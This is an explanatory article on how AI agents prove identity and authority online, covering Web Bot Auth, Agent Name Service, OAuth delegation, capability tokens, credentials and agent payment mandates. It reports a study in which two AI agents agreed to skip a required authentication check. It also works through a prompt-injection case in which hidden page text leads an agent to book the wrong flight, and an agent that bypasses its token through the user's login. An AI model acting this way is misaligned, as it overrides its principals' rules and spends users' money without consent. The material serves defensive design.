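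Mozilla called this "forced website certificate whitelisting by government dictate" and argued that its own audits were stricter and more open. In an open letter published by EFF, the Internet Society and a group of security researchers warned that browser makers would not be able to respond quickly to a bad certificate. The objectors could now cite Fina, which was on an EU trust list although Chrome, Apple and Mozilla had not accepted it. The requirement to show company names also brings back a display that browser makers had dropped because it was ineffective.

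The final text does allow browser makers to take precautions when they have substantiated concerns about particular certificates. The preamble contains a broader assurance that the law doesn't affect their freedom to protect web security as they see fit, but Termont and Esteves point out that the preamble is not binding. They are also wary of the EU's lists, because the national bodies that decide who gets on them could become gatekeepers too.

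DigiNotar's history doesn't settle the argument. The company was in the browsers' root stores and on the Dutch telecom regulator's register, but the intruder still got in. Most browser makers had withdrawn their trust in DigiNotar eleven days before the regulator removed it from the register on September 14.

The EU certificate can also be a separate statement of the company's identity, linked to an ordinary website certificate. Browser makers could then keep their own rules for securing connections, while public bodies decide who may vouch for company names. The same division would suit agents. An operator could use a key to prove that it controls agentco.example, and attach a statement from someone else about which company owns that name.

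## How can a website tell which operator's agent is calling?

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for operators to sign the web requests their agents send. As with DKIM, agentco.example publishes a public key under its own domain, and airline.example fetches the key and checks the signature. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting signatures that July. An IETF working group started in October 2025 and planned to submit finished standards by April 2026. The group did not adopt the current draft, by Meunier and Major of Cloudflare and Google, until September 1.

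The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter covers search crawlers and agents that visit websites for people. It excludes interfaces built only for programs. It also excludes authenticating the person behind an agent, rating agents, and defining a vocabulary for their intentions.

### One signed request

Suppose Ana's agent asks for the airline's fares page. Its request looks roughly like this:

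```
GET /fares HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agentco.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796428800; expires=1796428860;
                 keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature):
```

Web Bot Auth uses the last three headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the location of AgentCo's keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the start and end times of its validity (here one minute apart), and a hash of the public key. `Signature` contains the signature.

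The covered parts are the type of request (`@method`), the site's name (`@authority`), the page (`@path`) and the `Signature-Agent` entry. The agent writes them out as a short text and signs it:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": airline.example
"@path": /fares
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agentco.example"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input)
```

*s* = Sign(AgentCo's private key, this text)

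When the request arrives, the airline's software does the following:

1. It fetches AgentCo's list of public keys from `https://agentco.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. This is an HTTPS connection, so the software also checks agentco.example's website certificate.
2. It picks the key whose hash matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the dates.
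4. It keeps a copy of the key list, so that it doesn't have to fetch the list for every request.

If the airline can't reach the key list and has no copy, it can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this separately from a failed check. A site also can't infer anything from an unsigned request, which could come from a person, an agent working in someone's browser, or a crawler that doesn't use the protocol.

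The airline has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise a swindler could publish a key at swindle.example, make one signed visit so that the airline stores the key, and then sign a second request that names agentco.example. If the airline's software looked up the key by its hash alone, it would find the stored copy, accept the signature and attribute the request to AgentCo. AgentCo couldn't detect this, because nobody would have fetched its key list.

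Fetching keys from an address that a stranger supplies is risky, because an attacker could direct the software to a machine inside the airline's private network or to a file so large that it ties up the server. The draft therefore recommends limiting which addresses the software contacts, how much it downloads and how long it waits.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at agentco.example signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. It also doesn't show that the domain still belongs to the same party as last year. If AgentCo let the domain lapse, the next owner could publish new keys there and inherit AgentCo's reputation.

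The signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. Under the draft, it must cover the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` entry, and may also cover the type of request and the page. It covers the body, where a booking form usually puts the passenger's name and the price, only if the agent adds a hash of the body. Without that hash, an intermediary could change $400 to $4,000 and the signature would still pass.

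Meunier and Major left the hash of the request body optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. An agent that buys things still has good reason to include the hash.

### Why the web address is the name

The airline identifies AgentCo by the address of its key list. That address stays the same when AgentCo replaces a key, so the airline's records carry over. To replace a key, AgentCo adds the new one to the list, keeps the old one there until it expires, and then removes it. If the airline identified AgentCo by the key itself, it would have to start a new record after every replacement.

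Similarly, a mail domain can switch to a new DKIM selector, and a website can install a new certificate, without changing its name.

An operator may also put its keys in an ordinary file at another address. That address identifies only the file, because any customer of a shared host may be able to publish one. For example, a key at `platform.example/users/eve/keys.json` doesn't show that platform.example vouches for Eve. The standard `.well-known` location identifies the domain, because web standards reserve that path for the domain's operator.

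### Replay, stolen keys and fresh starts

If a signature covers only the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` entry, anyone who sees the request can copy the signature and use it at the same site until it expires, for any page, any type of request and any body. HTTPS hides the request from others on the same Wi-Fi network, so a thief is more likely to be someone who can see it after decryption, such as a person with access to the site's logs.

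The draft recommends that signatures last no longer than 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare doesn't check whether somebody has already used a signature. A site that wants to check for reuse can ask the agent to include a nonce (a random value meant for one use) and refuse any nonce it has seen before. The site's servers must then share an up-to-date record of used nonces, which is hard for a large site to maintain.

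If a thief steals AgentCo's private key, AgentCo can remove the matching public key from its list, but it has no way to notify the airline. The stolen key keeps working until the airline's saved copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. Short signature lifetimes, which Meunier and Major describe as the only faster remedy, help only against copied signatures, because a thief with the key can keep making new ones.

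| | Web Bot Auth | DKIM | Website certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the checker gets the key | From the operator's web address | From the domain's DNS records | From the certificate the site sends |
| What happens if someone reuses a signature | It works at the same site until it expires | It works for any recipient | It fails, because each connection uses a new random number |
| How the owner stops a stolen key | Removes it from the list and waits for saved copies to expire | Removes the DNS record and waits for saved copies to expire | Asks the authority to revoke the certificate, which browsers may not notice, or waits for it to expire |

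Web Bot Auth protects against replay better than DKIM but not as well as HTTPS. Its lack of revocation matters less than it may seem, because revocation often failed for website certificates, and a one-day wait is much shorter than the 47-day maximum lifetime that those certificates will have from 2029. But a thief could still do a lot of damage in AgentCo's name in a day.

None of the three systems stops an operator with a bad record from registering a new domain and starting again. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed their protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. As with email, sites may respond by distrusting every new domain, which would hurt honest newcomers.

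### The Agent Name Service

A Web Bot Auth address usually identifies a whole operator or product, while the Agent Name Service (ANS) names each version of an agent. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), described a universal directory in which agents could find and check one another, with certificates that an authority could revoke. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties each name to a domain. Its authors' affiliations include the domain seller GoDaddy and the network equipment maker Cisco.

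GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* sets out how registration works. For faresearch.example, the steps would be:

1. The operator submits version 1.0.0 of its agent under a name such as `ans://v1.0.0.fares.faresearch.example`.
2. A registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain. For domains registered elsewhere than GoDaddy, it uses ACME.
3. The operator receives two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate from a public authority. The other comes from a private authority and names the exact version of the agent.
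4. The operator publishes DNS records for the agent, and the registration authority enters the registration in a public, tamper-evident log like those for website certificates.

Before sending Ana's search to this agent, AgentCo could choose how thoroughly to check it. The "Bronze" level uses only certificates. "Silver" also compares them with records the domain's owner publishes in the DNS, using a system called DANE. "Gold" adds a check of the log.

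*ans registry*, GoDaddy's description of the system, gives the example of a company whose agent is about to pay $50,000 to an agent that collects money for a supplier. The company needs to know whether the second agent belongs to the supplier and whether its code has changed since they last did business. The domain check is fairly good evidence that the agent belongs to the supplier. The version certificate is weaker evidence that the code is unchanged, because it shows which version the supplier registered but can't by itself prove that the server is running that version. Ten thousand copies of version 1.0.0 could also share one name, so ANS doesn't necessarily identify which copy made a mistake.

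The log is the main addition to what Web Bot Auth offers. If an intruder registered a false agent under faresearch.example, the operator could find the entry, but only if somebody was watching the log. Cloudflare's experience with the 1.1.1.1 certificates shows how easily a company can miss such an entry.

ANS and Web Bot Auth also differ in that GoDaddy's ANS service supports the protocols agents use to call tools and other agents, while the Web Bot Auth group has excluded them from its work. AgentCo might therefore use ANS to check faresearch.example's agent and Web Bot Auth to identify itself on the airline's website.

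The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took in ANS on November 10, 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). But ANS has several rivals, which Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes:

- **Verisign** proposes two new types of DNS record, one for an agent's connection details and one for listing where to find such records.
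- **Identity Digital** proposes DNSid, which links an agent to a responsible party and keeps that history when the domain changes hands. This could help with the lapsed-domain problem.
- **Groundmark** does without a central registration authority. The agent signs its requests with a key whose public half is in the DNS, and an identity service confirms details about the operator and has to disclose how it checked them.

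In July, the IETF held an exploratory session on finding agents through the DNS, but by September it had not formed a working group. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* discusses the domain industry's commercial interest in these proposals. GoDaddy, Verisign and Identity Digital all make money from domain names, and a system that names every agent could bring them more business.

### Who signs and who checks

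*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Google has since begun to sign some requests from Google-Agent, which browses and acts for users from Google's servers. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google tells websites to keep checking IP addresses and reverse DNS as well, because many of its requests are still unsigned. Google's *Changelog* dates this guidance to May 4, 2026, and lists no revisions through November 24.

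Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, also signs browser traffic. Rijo reports that the whole service uses one key and that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. For now, a website can tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not which customer's agent sent it. Mail receivers face a similar problem when thousands of companies send from the same servers.

Cloudflare verifies signatures for the websites behind its network, but operators must first register their key lists with Cloudflare. The draft requires no earlier relationship between an operator and a site, so registration is Cloudflare's own condition. The hosting company Vercel and the shopping platform Shopify also support the protocol.

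There is little data on how much of this traffic is signed. Google doesn't say what share of Google-Agent's requests carry signatures. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Jesus and Morrison describe a Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, after removing categories such as advertising servers. They report that 78% had a robots.txt file, which gives crawlers instructions, and 4% used it to state their preferences about AI. The scan also looked for Web Bot Auth key lists, but they give no figure for these.

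Even that figure would be little help in estimating how many websites check signatures. A domain publishes a key list if it wants to sign its own requests, so a site that only receives visitors doesn't need one. Researchers can count DMARC records in the public DNS, but a website can check signatures without publishing anything. Reliable adoption figures would have to come from companies such as Cloudflare that see the traffic, or from a survey of site owners.

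### Do websites need to know intent instead?

A site owner may care less about who runs an agent than about what the agent will do. Akamai's *Agentic AI Is Here* gives the example of a customer who uses an AI bot to book a table at a restaurant. The same bot could book every table within seconds, and both sets of requests could carry the same valid signature. As Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity*, an identity layer shows a site who is calling but not whether to grant access.

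Akamai and DataDome both sell tools for detecting unwanted bots, and DataDome's co-founder argues for an intent-based approach in TechRadar's *From crawlers to AI agents*. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make the objection wrong. Email has the same problem, since spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains.

Meunier and Major let an agent declare its purpose in a header covered by its signature. But such statements have no agreed vocabulary, and the working group won't write one. The signature would also show only that AgentCo's key signed the statement "booking one table", and that statement could be false. If the agent then booked forty tables, the restaurant would at least have the signed statement as evidence that the agent had not done what it declared.

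The main reply to the objection is that a site must be able to recognise a returning agent to judge it by its past conduct. Meunier and Major make this recognition the first aim of the protocol. A restaurant that knows agentco.example by a stable address can limit how many tables the operator books per hour, compare its bookings with its cancellations, and refuse it after repeated abuse. If the restaurant had only IP addresses to go by, the operator could escape the limit by moving to new ones.

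Google suggests that sites that need to respond quickly can answer a request first and check the signature afterwards. They can then apply any penalty to the caller's future requests, which also requires the caller's identifier to stay the same from one request to the next.

The reply works less well for operators with many customers. If one of AgentCo's million customers books all the tables to resell them, agentco.example gets the bad record, and blocking that address would shut out Ana too. The threat of a block gives AgentCo a reason to police its customers, much as mail services limit accounts that might send spam. But a small restaurant has little leverage over a large operator, and it can't set a separate limit for each customer unless it learns something about them.

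A record of past conduct also can't protect the restaurant from an agent on its first visit, or from a well-regarded agent that a malicious web page has just hijacked. For these cases, Loosemore recommends limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, and a way to undo it. The restaurant could allow two tables per booking and ask for a deposit on larger parties. These rules would work even if the agent used Ana's own browser and signed nothing.

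## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

A Web Bot Auth signature can show airline.example that a request came from AgentCo, but it doesn't identify Ana or include her $400 limit. Ana could give the agent her password, or let it work in a browser where she has already logged in, but then the airline sees only Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an IETF standard, calls an arrangement impersonation when the service can't tell one party from the other. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the request identifies both Ana and the agent.

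With Ana's password, the agent can also cancel her other trips or change her email address. To stop the agent, she has to change the password. With delegation, the airline can limit the agent to certain actions, log them separately from hers, and cut it off without locking Ana out.

Impersonation is still common. *AI Identity* cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

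### How Ana approves an agent through OAuth

OAuth is older than AI agents. A calendar service can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline, for example. It relies on an authorization server, which checks who the user is, asks for consent and issues tokens. The airline may run this server itself. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, recommend the same process for agents:

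1. AgentCo sends Ana's browser to the airline's authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the list. AgentCo never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to AgentCo with a temporary code.
4. AgentCo passes the code to the server and proves its own identity with its own key.
5. The server returns an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests.

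The token names Ana as the subject (`sub`) and AgentCo as the client (`client_id`), and lists the permissions (`scope`). The airline can check the token's signature or query the authorization server about it. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, so Kasselman and colleagues prefer ones that expire soon and work at only one service.

A plain permission such as `flights:book` can't include a $400 limit. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets AgentCo request a permission that does, but the airline's systems have to interpret and enforce the limit.

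Ana also needs an account at the airline, and has to repeat the process at every other site she wants the agent to use. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of tokens that any site could check if it trusts Ana's login provider, such as Google. One token identifies Ana, and another describes the agent. Ana signs a third, the delegation token, which contains references to the other two, the limits she sets for the agent and an expiry time. However, the login provider may learn which sites her agents visit.

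### Adding a second agent

AgentCo wants faresearch.example to look up fares under Ana's authority. If it handed over its own token, faresearch.example could also book. Under Jones's standard, AgentCo can instead exchange its token for a more limited one. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which identifies faresearch.example. If the server agrees, it might issue this:

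```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "fares:read",
  "exp": 1796429400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://faresearch.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://agentco.example" }
  }
}
```

The subject is still Ana. The outer `act` (short for actor) names faresearch.example, which is using the token now, and the inner `act` names AgentCo, which acted before it. `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that should accept it, and `exp` is the expiry time.

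The list of actors in an exchanged OAuth 2.0 token doesn't prove that the recorded delegation happened or that authority narrowed at each step. The authorization server decides whether the new token is narrower than the old one, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording a chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that earlier actors in the list are only informational, and that the standard has no rules for preserving or validating the list from one exchange to the next. Because the agents don't sign their own steps, a token can list a sequence of delegations that never happened, according to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*.

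The new token also has no lasting link to the old one. If Ana cancels AgentCo's permission, the token held by faresearch.example may keep working until it expires, unless the authorization server's developers built a way to cancel both.

Prasad and colleagues propose that each actor sign its step, much as each forwarder signs a message under DKIM2. Their draft also lets the authorization server hide some actors from the recipient, because AgentCo may not want every airline to know which fare services it hires.

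### What attenuation requires

Suppose each permission has a set of allowed actions *A*, a budget *B* and an expiry time *T*. When one agent passes authority to the next, attenuation requires all three of these to hold:

*A*(new) ⊆ *A*(old)

*B*(new) ≤ *B*(old)

*T*(new) ≤ *T*(old)

The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the new set was also in the old one. In Ana's case:

| Step | Actions | Budget | Expiry |
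|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to agentco.example | Read fares, buy one ticket | $400 | Midnight tonight |
| agentco.example to faresearch.example | Read fares | $0 | In ten minutes |

If faresearch.example hires another agent three minutes later, it can pass on permission to read fares for at most seven minutes. However long the chain gets, the last agent can't hold more authority than Ana gave the first. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, since a rule that holds at every step holds for the whole chain. The proof also covers obligations, such as "ask Ana before paying", which an agent may add to but not remove.

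The proof holds only if the token contains the actual limits, not just a label like `flights:book`, and the service can evaluate them. Both ends also have to agree on which permissions include others, such as whether permission to buy a ticket includes choosing a seat for $30. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that any system of attenuation needs such an ordering of permissions, and that the ordering differs from one field to another. Airlines and hospitals, for example, would need different orderings.

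The rule does not stop agents from jointly overspending a budget. If AgentCo gives two booking agents $400 each, both steps obey the rule, but together the agents can spend $800 of Ana's money. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that a limit inside a token caps only that token's spending, so somebody else has to track the total. The airline can do this if both agents buy from it. But if one books a flight and the other a hotel, neither seller sees both purchases, so AgentCo or whoever handles Ana's payments has to track the total, perhaps using a signed payment mandate.

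### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

With token exchange, AgentCo has to contact the authorization server every time it wants a narrower token. A capability token contains its own permissions, and whoever holds it can add restrictions without contacting anyone.

Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a hash function that takes a key as its first input. Suppose the airline issues a macaroon to AgentCo, and AgentCo adds the last line before passing it on:

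```
tag 0 = Hash(airline's secret, "token 4471")
tag 1 = Hash(tag 0, "one ticket, at most $400, until midnight")
tag 2 = Hash(tag 1, "read fares only, until 14:10")
```

AgentCo receives the first two lines of text and tag 1. It adds the third line, computes tag 2, and gives faresearch.example all three lines but only tag 2. Faresearch.example can't work backwards from tag 2 to tag 1, so it can't remove the restriction AgentCo added. The airline knows the secret, so it can recompute the tags and confirm that nobody has changed the text.

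Checking a macaroon requires the secret used to make it, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. Macaroons therefore suit an airline that checks its own tokens, but not a group of strangers who need to check each other's.

Biscuit, a newer format, uses digital signatures instead. The token is a series of signed blocks, and each holder can add a block but can't alter the earlier ones. Anyone with the first signer's public key can check the whole series. Biscuit doesn't specify where to find that key or how to attach the token to a request. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) specifies both in a design called the Agent Identity Protocol.

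In Ana's case, software acting for her would sign the first block, which would contain the $400 limit. AgentCo would sign a second block that names faresearch.example, narrows the permission to reading fares, and states the purpose. The airline would fetch the first signer's public key from a web address, check both signatures, and reject the token if the second block allowed anything the first did not. A helper that exists for only a few minutes can use its public key as its name and doesn't need a web address.

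Prakash found that each added step made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer, and that checking a token with five added steps took less than a millisecond. In ten runs of a task that two agents carried out with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol accounted for about 2.4 of 2,749 milliseconds, and the language model took nearly all the rest. *Access Control for Agentic AI* reports that another system, cA2A, needed about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

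The security results are less informative. Prakash's software rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have: a limit on the number of steps and a requirement to state a purpose. Prakash ran the tests on a single computer. They show that the software enforces its own rules there, but not how well it would withstand an attacker looking for new weaknesses.

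Nobody can revoke a token that AgentCo has already narrowed and passed on, even if Ana changes her mind. Prakash recommends that tokens last less than an hour, which is much shorter than the lifetime of a website certificate but still long enough to buy a ticket. South, in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, suggests also limiting the number of uses, though the airline would then have to count them. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter design in which the service rechecks every step of the chain for revocation on each request. That stops a cancelled token sooner, but the service needs up-to-date revocation information.

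### Credentials that the agent carries

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone or something, which the holder can show to anyone. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) combine verifiable credentials with decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which are names that agents can create for themselves. A public document lists the keys that belong to each name and is often stored on a distributed ledger, a record that several organisations maintain together.

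Ana's agent might carry a credential stating that it may buy one ticket for up to $400. The airline would look up the issuer's key and check the credential's signature. It would also look up the agent's key and have the agent sign, to confirm that the agent isn't using a stolen copy.

The issuer takes no part in this check, so it doesn't learn where Ana's agent shops. South and colleagues add that the holder can choose which facts in a credential to reveal. The agent could show its spending limit without showing Ana's home address. But they point out that OAuth has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, and that building the same for credentials would take more work.

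A DID proves that an agent controls a key, but anyone can create a DID. Prakash calls the problem circular because the airline needs some outside reason to trust the name, which usually means relying on an organisation it already knows. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues say they haven't settled who should count as a trustworthy issuer, but suggest adapting the EU's official lists.

Working prototypes exist, including *AgentDID* (2026), which runs on a test version of the Ethereum ledger. But adoption of DIDs has been limited even among people. Prakash reports that the company Block gave up its own DID project in late 2024 because it couldn't make digital wallets easy enough to use. Software agents wouldn't have that difficulty with wallets.

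| | Authorization server | Capability token | Credential with a DID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be online besides the agent and the airline? | The server, whenever an agent needs a new token | Nobody, once the airline has the first signer's key | The ledger, unless the airline has saved the keys |
| Whom must the airline trust? | The server | The first signer | The issuer and those who run the ledger |
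| What can a stranger check? | That the server issued the token, but not that each step narrowed it | Every step, with Biscuit or AIP; nothing, with a macaroon | Who issued the credential and whether the agent controls the DID |

The three approaches can be combined, for example by putting a verifiable credential inside an ordinary login token. South and colleagues expect hybrids to be the most practical.

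### Crossing from one organisation to another

OAuth works well for Ana, AgentCo and one airline because the airline can issue the token it later checks. It stops working when AgentCo's server issues a permission, faresearch.example narrows it, and the airline has never dealt with either company.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend an extension of OAuth for crossing such boundaries. AgentCo asks its own authorization server for a signed statement addressed to the airline's server, and exchanges that statement for a token the airline will accept. But the airline's server must already trust AgentCo's. Two companies can arrange that trust in advance if they have a contract, but not if they are strangers.

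*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, lists what a solution for strangers would need. The airline should be able to confirm from the token alone that no step widened the permission and that no agent along the way replaced Ana's name with someone else's. It also has to check separately whether the agent may change bookings at all and whether this particular booking is Ana's. If it checks only the first, somebody could trick the agent into changing someone else's booking. If it handles the second by giving the agent all of Ana's rights, a hijacked agent can do anything she can.

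The airline should also be able to decide without contacting AgentCo on every request. Such calls would cause delays, failures and a loss of privacy, as browsers' revocation checks do. But without them, the airline may accept a permission that Ana cancelled a minute ago. Reece's compromise is for the airline to keep a signed list of cancelled permissions and to refuse requests when its copy is too old. A shorter maximum age is safer but less convenient. An hour could be acceptable for a fare search, but probably not for a $400 purchase.

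First contact remains a problem under any of these designs, because a downloaded key doesn't prove which company is behind it. Reece argues that no mechanism can remove this uncertainty, although the two sides only need to deal with it once.

Somebody also has to sign for Ana, probably AgentCo or a login provider, because most people have neither a domain nor a signing key. If AgentCo signs, the airline will have only AgentCo's word that Ana agreed, even if every signature in the chain is valid.

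According to Reece, no widely deployed system lets a service in one organisation check a narrowed, multi-step permission from another without contacting that organisation, while also handling revocation and keeping usable records.

### Two agents that agreed to skip a check

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a small test of agents that check each other's credentials. They set up two organisations with two agents each, running on OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary software created and verified the signatures. The researchers described the steps of the procedure in each agent's instructions, and the language model decided when to send a credential, call the verification software or move on.

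The researchers ran the procedure more than 800 times. Success rates varied widely between models and between the two organisations, even though the instructions were nearly identical. Some agents forgot data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for a message that never came. Others misspelled or dropped part of a credential while copying it, so the signature no longer matched.

These failures mostly stopped the procedure, which is inconvenient but safe. In one run, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself. The two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough and issued a credential, even though their instructions required both checks.

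One incident doesn't establish a failure rate, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how they built the system. But a security check that two agents can talk each other out of is weak even if they rarely do so, because an attacker can keep trying. The researchers plan to have ordinary code handle credentials in fixed steps. The model would still start conversations and decide what information to share.

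Kasselman and colleagues go further and say the language model must never have access to credentials. The surrounding software should attach the token to the request, so a malicious web page can't get the model to reveal it. The airline should also make its own check, because it can't know how carefully AgentCo wrote its software.

The same reasoning applies when Ana has to approve something. According to Kasselman and colleagues, an "OK" button in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. The authorization server should ask her separately, for example through a notification on her phone, and record the answer. Reece would tie each approval to one exact action and let it work only once. Otherwise an agent could show Ana a $380 fare and use her approval to buy a different ticket.

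### A valid token in the hands of a misled agent

Suppose AgentCo's agent reads a travel page with hidden text telling it to book a $395 flight to the wrong city. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read. The agent obeys and presents its token. The signatures are valid, the price is under $400 and the token hasn't expired, so the airline sells the ticket.

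*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes prompt injection as a way around authorization, because an agent that follows text from an untrusted page does so with the authority Ana gave it. The review recommends checking each action when the agent attempts it, including where the idea for the action came from. AgentCo's software could detect that the new destination came from a web page rather than from Ana, and stop to ask her. The airline can't detect this, because it receives only the finished request.

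Narrower permission limits the damage. If the token named Lisbon and the travel date, the airline would refuse the other flight. But the agent could still harm Ana through a series of allowed actions, such as reading her passport details from one service and sending them in a message through another. *Bounded Agents* points out that OAuth's tokens don't restrict such combinations or account for what the agent has already done. Surapani and colleagues list this as one of the main unsolved problems.

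### From Ana's words to a permission

Ana says, "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon, no more than $400," instead of writing a list of allowed actions. Somebody has to decide whether the limit includes the $60 bag fee and whether a nine-hour stop is acceptable.

South and colleagues propose that a language model translate Ana's request into formal rules, which she then reviews before the agent starts. Ordinary software can enforce the rules reliably, even if the agent later misunderstands its task. The translation is less reliable, because Ana may miss a mistake, especially in a long list, and an attacker who can influence the translating model may obtain broader permission than she intended. If the system instead asks her about every doubtful point, she may start approving requests without reading them.

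A signature doesn't correct a permission that mistranslates the user's request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the original permission, and that cryptography only stops later agents from widening it. If the first token wrongly sets a $4,000 limit, every agent in the chain can follow the rules and still overspend.

South and colleagues therefore rely mainly on limiting access to particular resources, such as files, accounts and websites, which are easier to list than tasks. This works well for instructions like "don't open my financial records" but less well for ones like "find me a good flight".

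### Agents that use the website directly

All of these systems depend on the agent needing the token for access. An agent that clicks through the airline's web pages in Ana's browser doesn't need one, because it can use her existing login. Even if it had a valid token that only allowed it to read fares, it could ignore the token and buy a ticket with the card saved in her account. Reece distinguishes this from misusing a permission, because the agent never used the permission.

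AgentCo can prevent this by running the agent in a separate browser with none of Ana's logins. The airline could also refuse to let agents use a customer's ordinary login, but only if it could tell agents from customers. Otherwise it can ask Ana to confirm each purchase through something the agent doesn't control, such as her phone.

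## How do payment systems prove that a person approved an agent's purchase?

When a cardholder denies making an online purchase, the card networks' rules usually make the shop bear the loss. If the shop used 3-D Secure, which lets the cardholder's bank check the buyer during checkout, the bank usually bears the loss instead. Good evidence of consent can therefore spare the shop that loss.

The networks have also used these rules to spread new technology. In October 2015 they began charging many US losses from counterfeit cards to the shop or bank that had not adopted chip cards. A domain owner who enforces DMARC gets no comparable reward.

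If Ana's agent buys a $380 ticket and she later disputes the charge, the airline has to show that she gave the agent permission. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply evidence of that permission, and released version 0.2 in April 2026.

### Ana approves the finished basket

Besides the agent and the airline, a purchase under AP2 involves Ana's digital wallet, which holds her card details, and the airline's payment processor. It also involves a "trusted surface", the screen on which Ana sees what she is approving. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model in the trusted surface. This is because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a possible attacker.

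Suppose Ana has her phone in her hand when the agent finds the ticket:

1. The airline signs the basket, which contains the flight and the total price.
2. The agent computes a hash of the signed basket and drafts two documents, called mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana the contents. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and it signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to her wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
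5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches its latest basket.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket and takes the payment. The processor and the airline each return a signed receipt.

The signed contents are roughly:

```
h = Hash(basket signed by the airline)

Checkout Mandate:  signed basket, h
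Payment Mandate:   h, airline.example, $380, Ana's card
```

A thief can't use the Payment Mandate for another basket, because that basket would have a different hash. The wallet and the card network can check whom Ana agreed to pay and how much without seeing her itinerary. If she disputes the charge, an investigator can use *h* to match the payment to the flight.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job when the buyer approves the finished basket. AP2 adds more when the buyer is absent.

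### Ana sets limits and goes to bed

If Ana asks the agent to buy a ticket overnight should the fare drop below $400, there is no basket for her to approve yet. She approves a pair of "open" mandates containing her limits, and the agent later signs a pair of "closed" mandates for the actual purchase:

| | Approved by Ana in the evening | Signed by the agent at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | One ticket from a list of flights, sold by airline.example | The airline's signed basket and its hash *h* |
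| Payment Mandate | At most $400, paid to airline.example | *h*, $380, airline.example, Ana's card |
| Link between them | The agent's public key | A hash of the open mandate |

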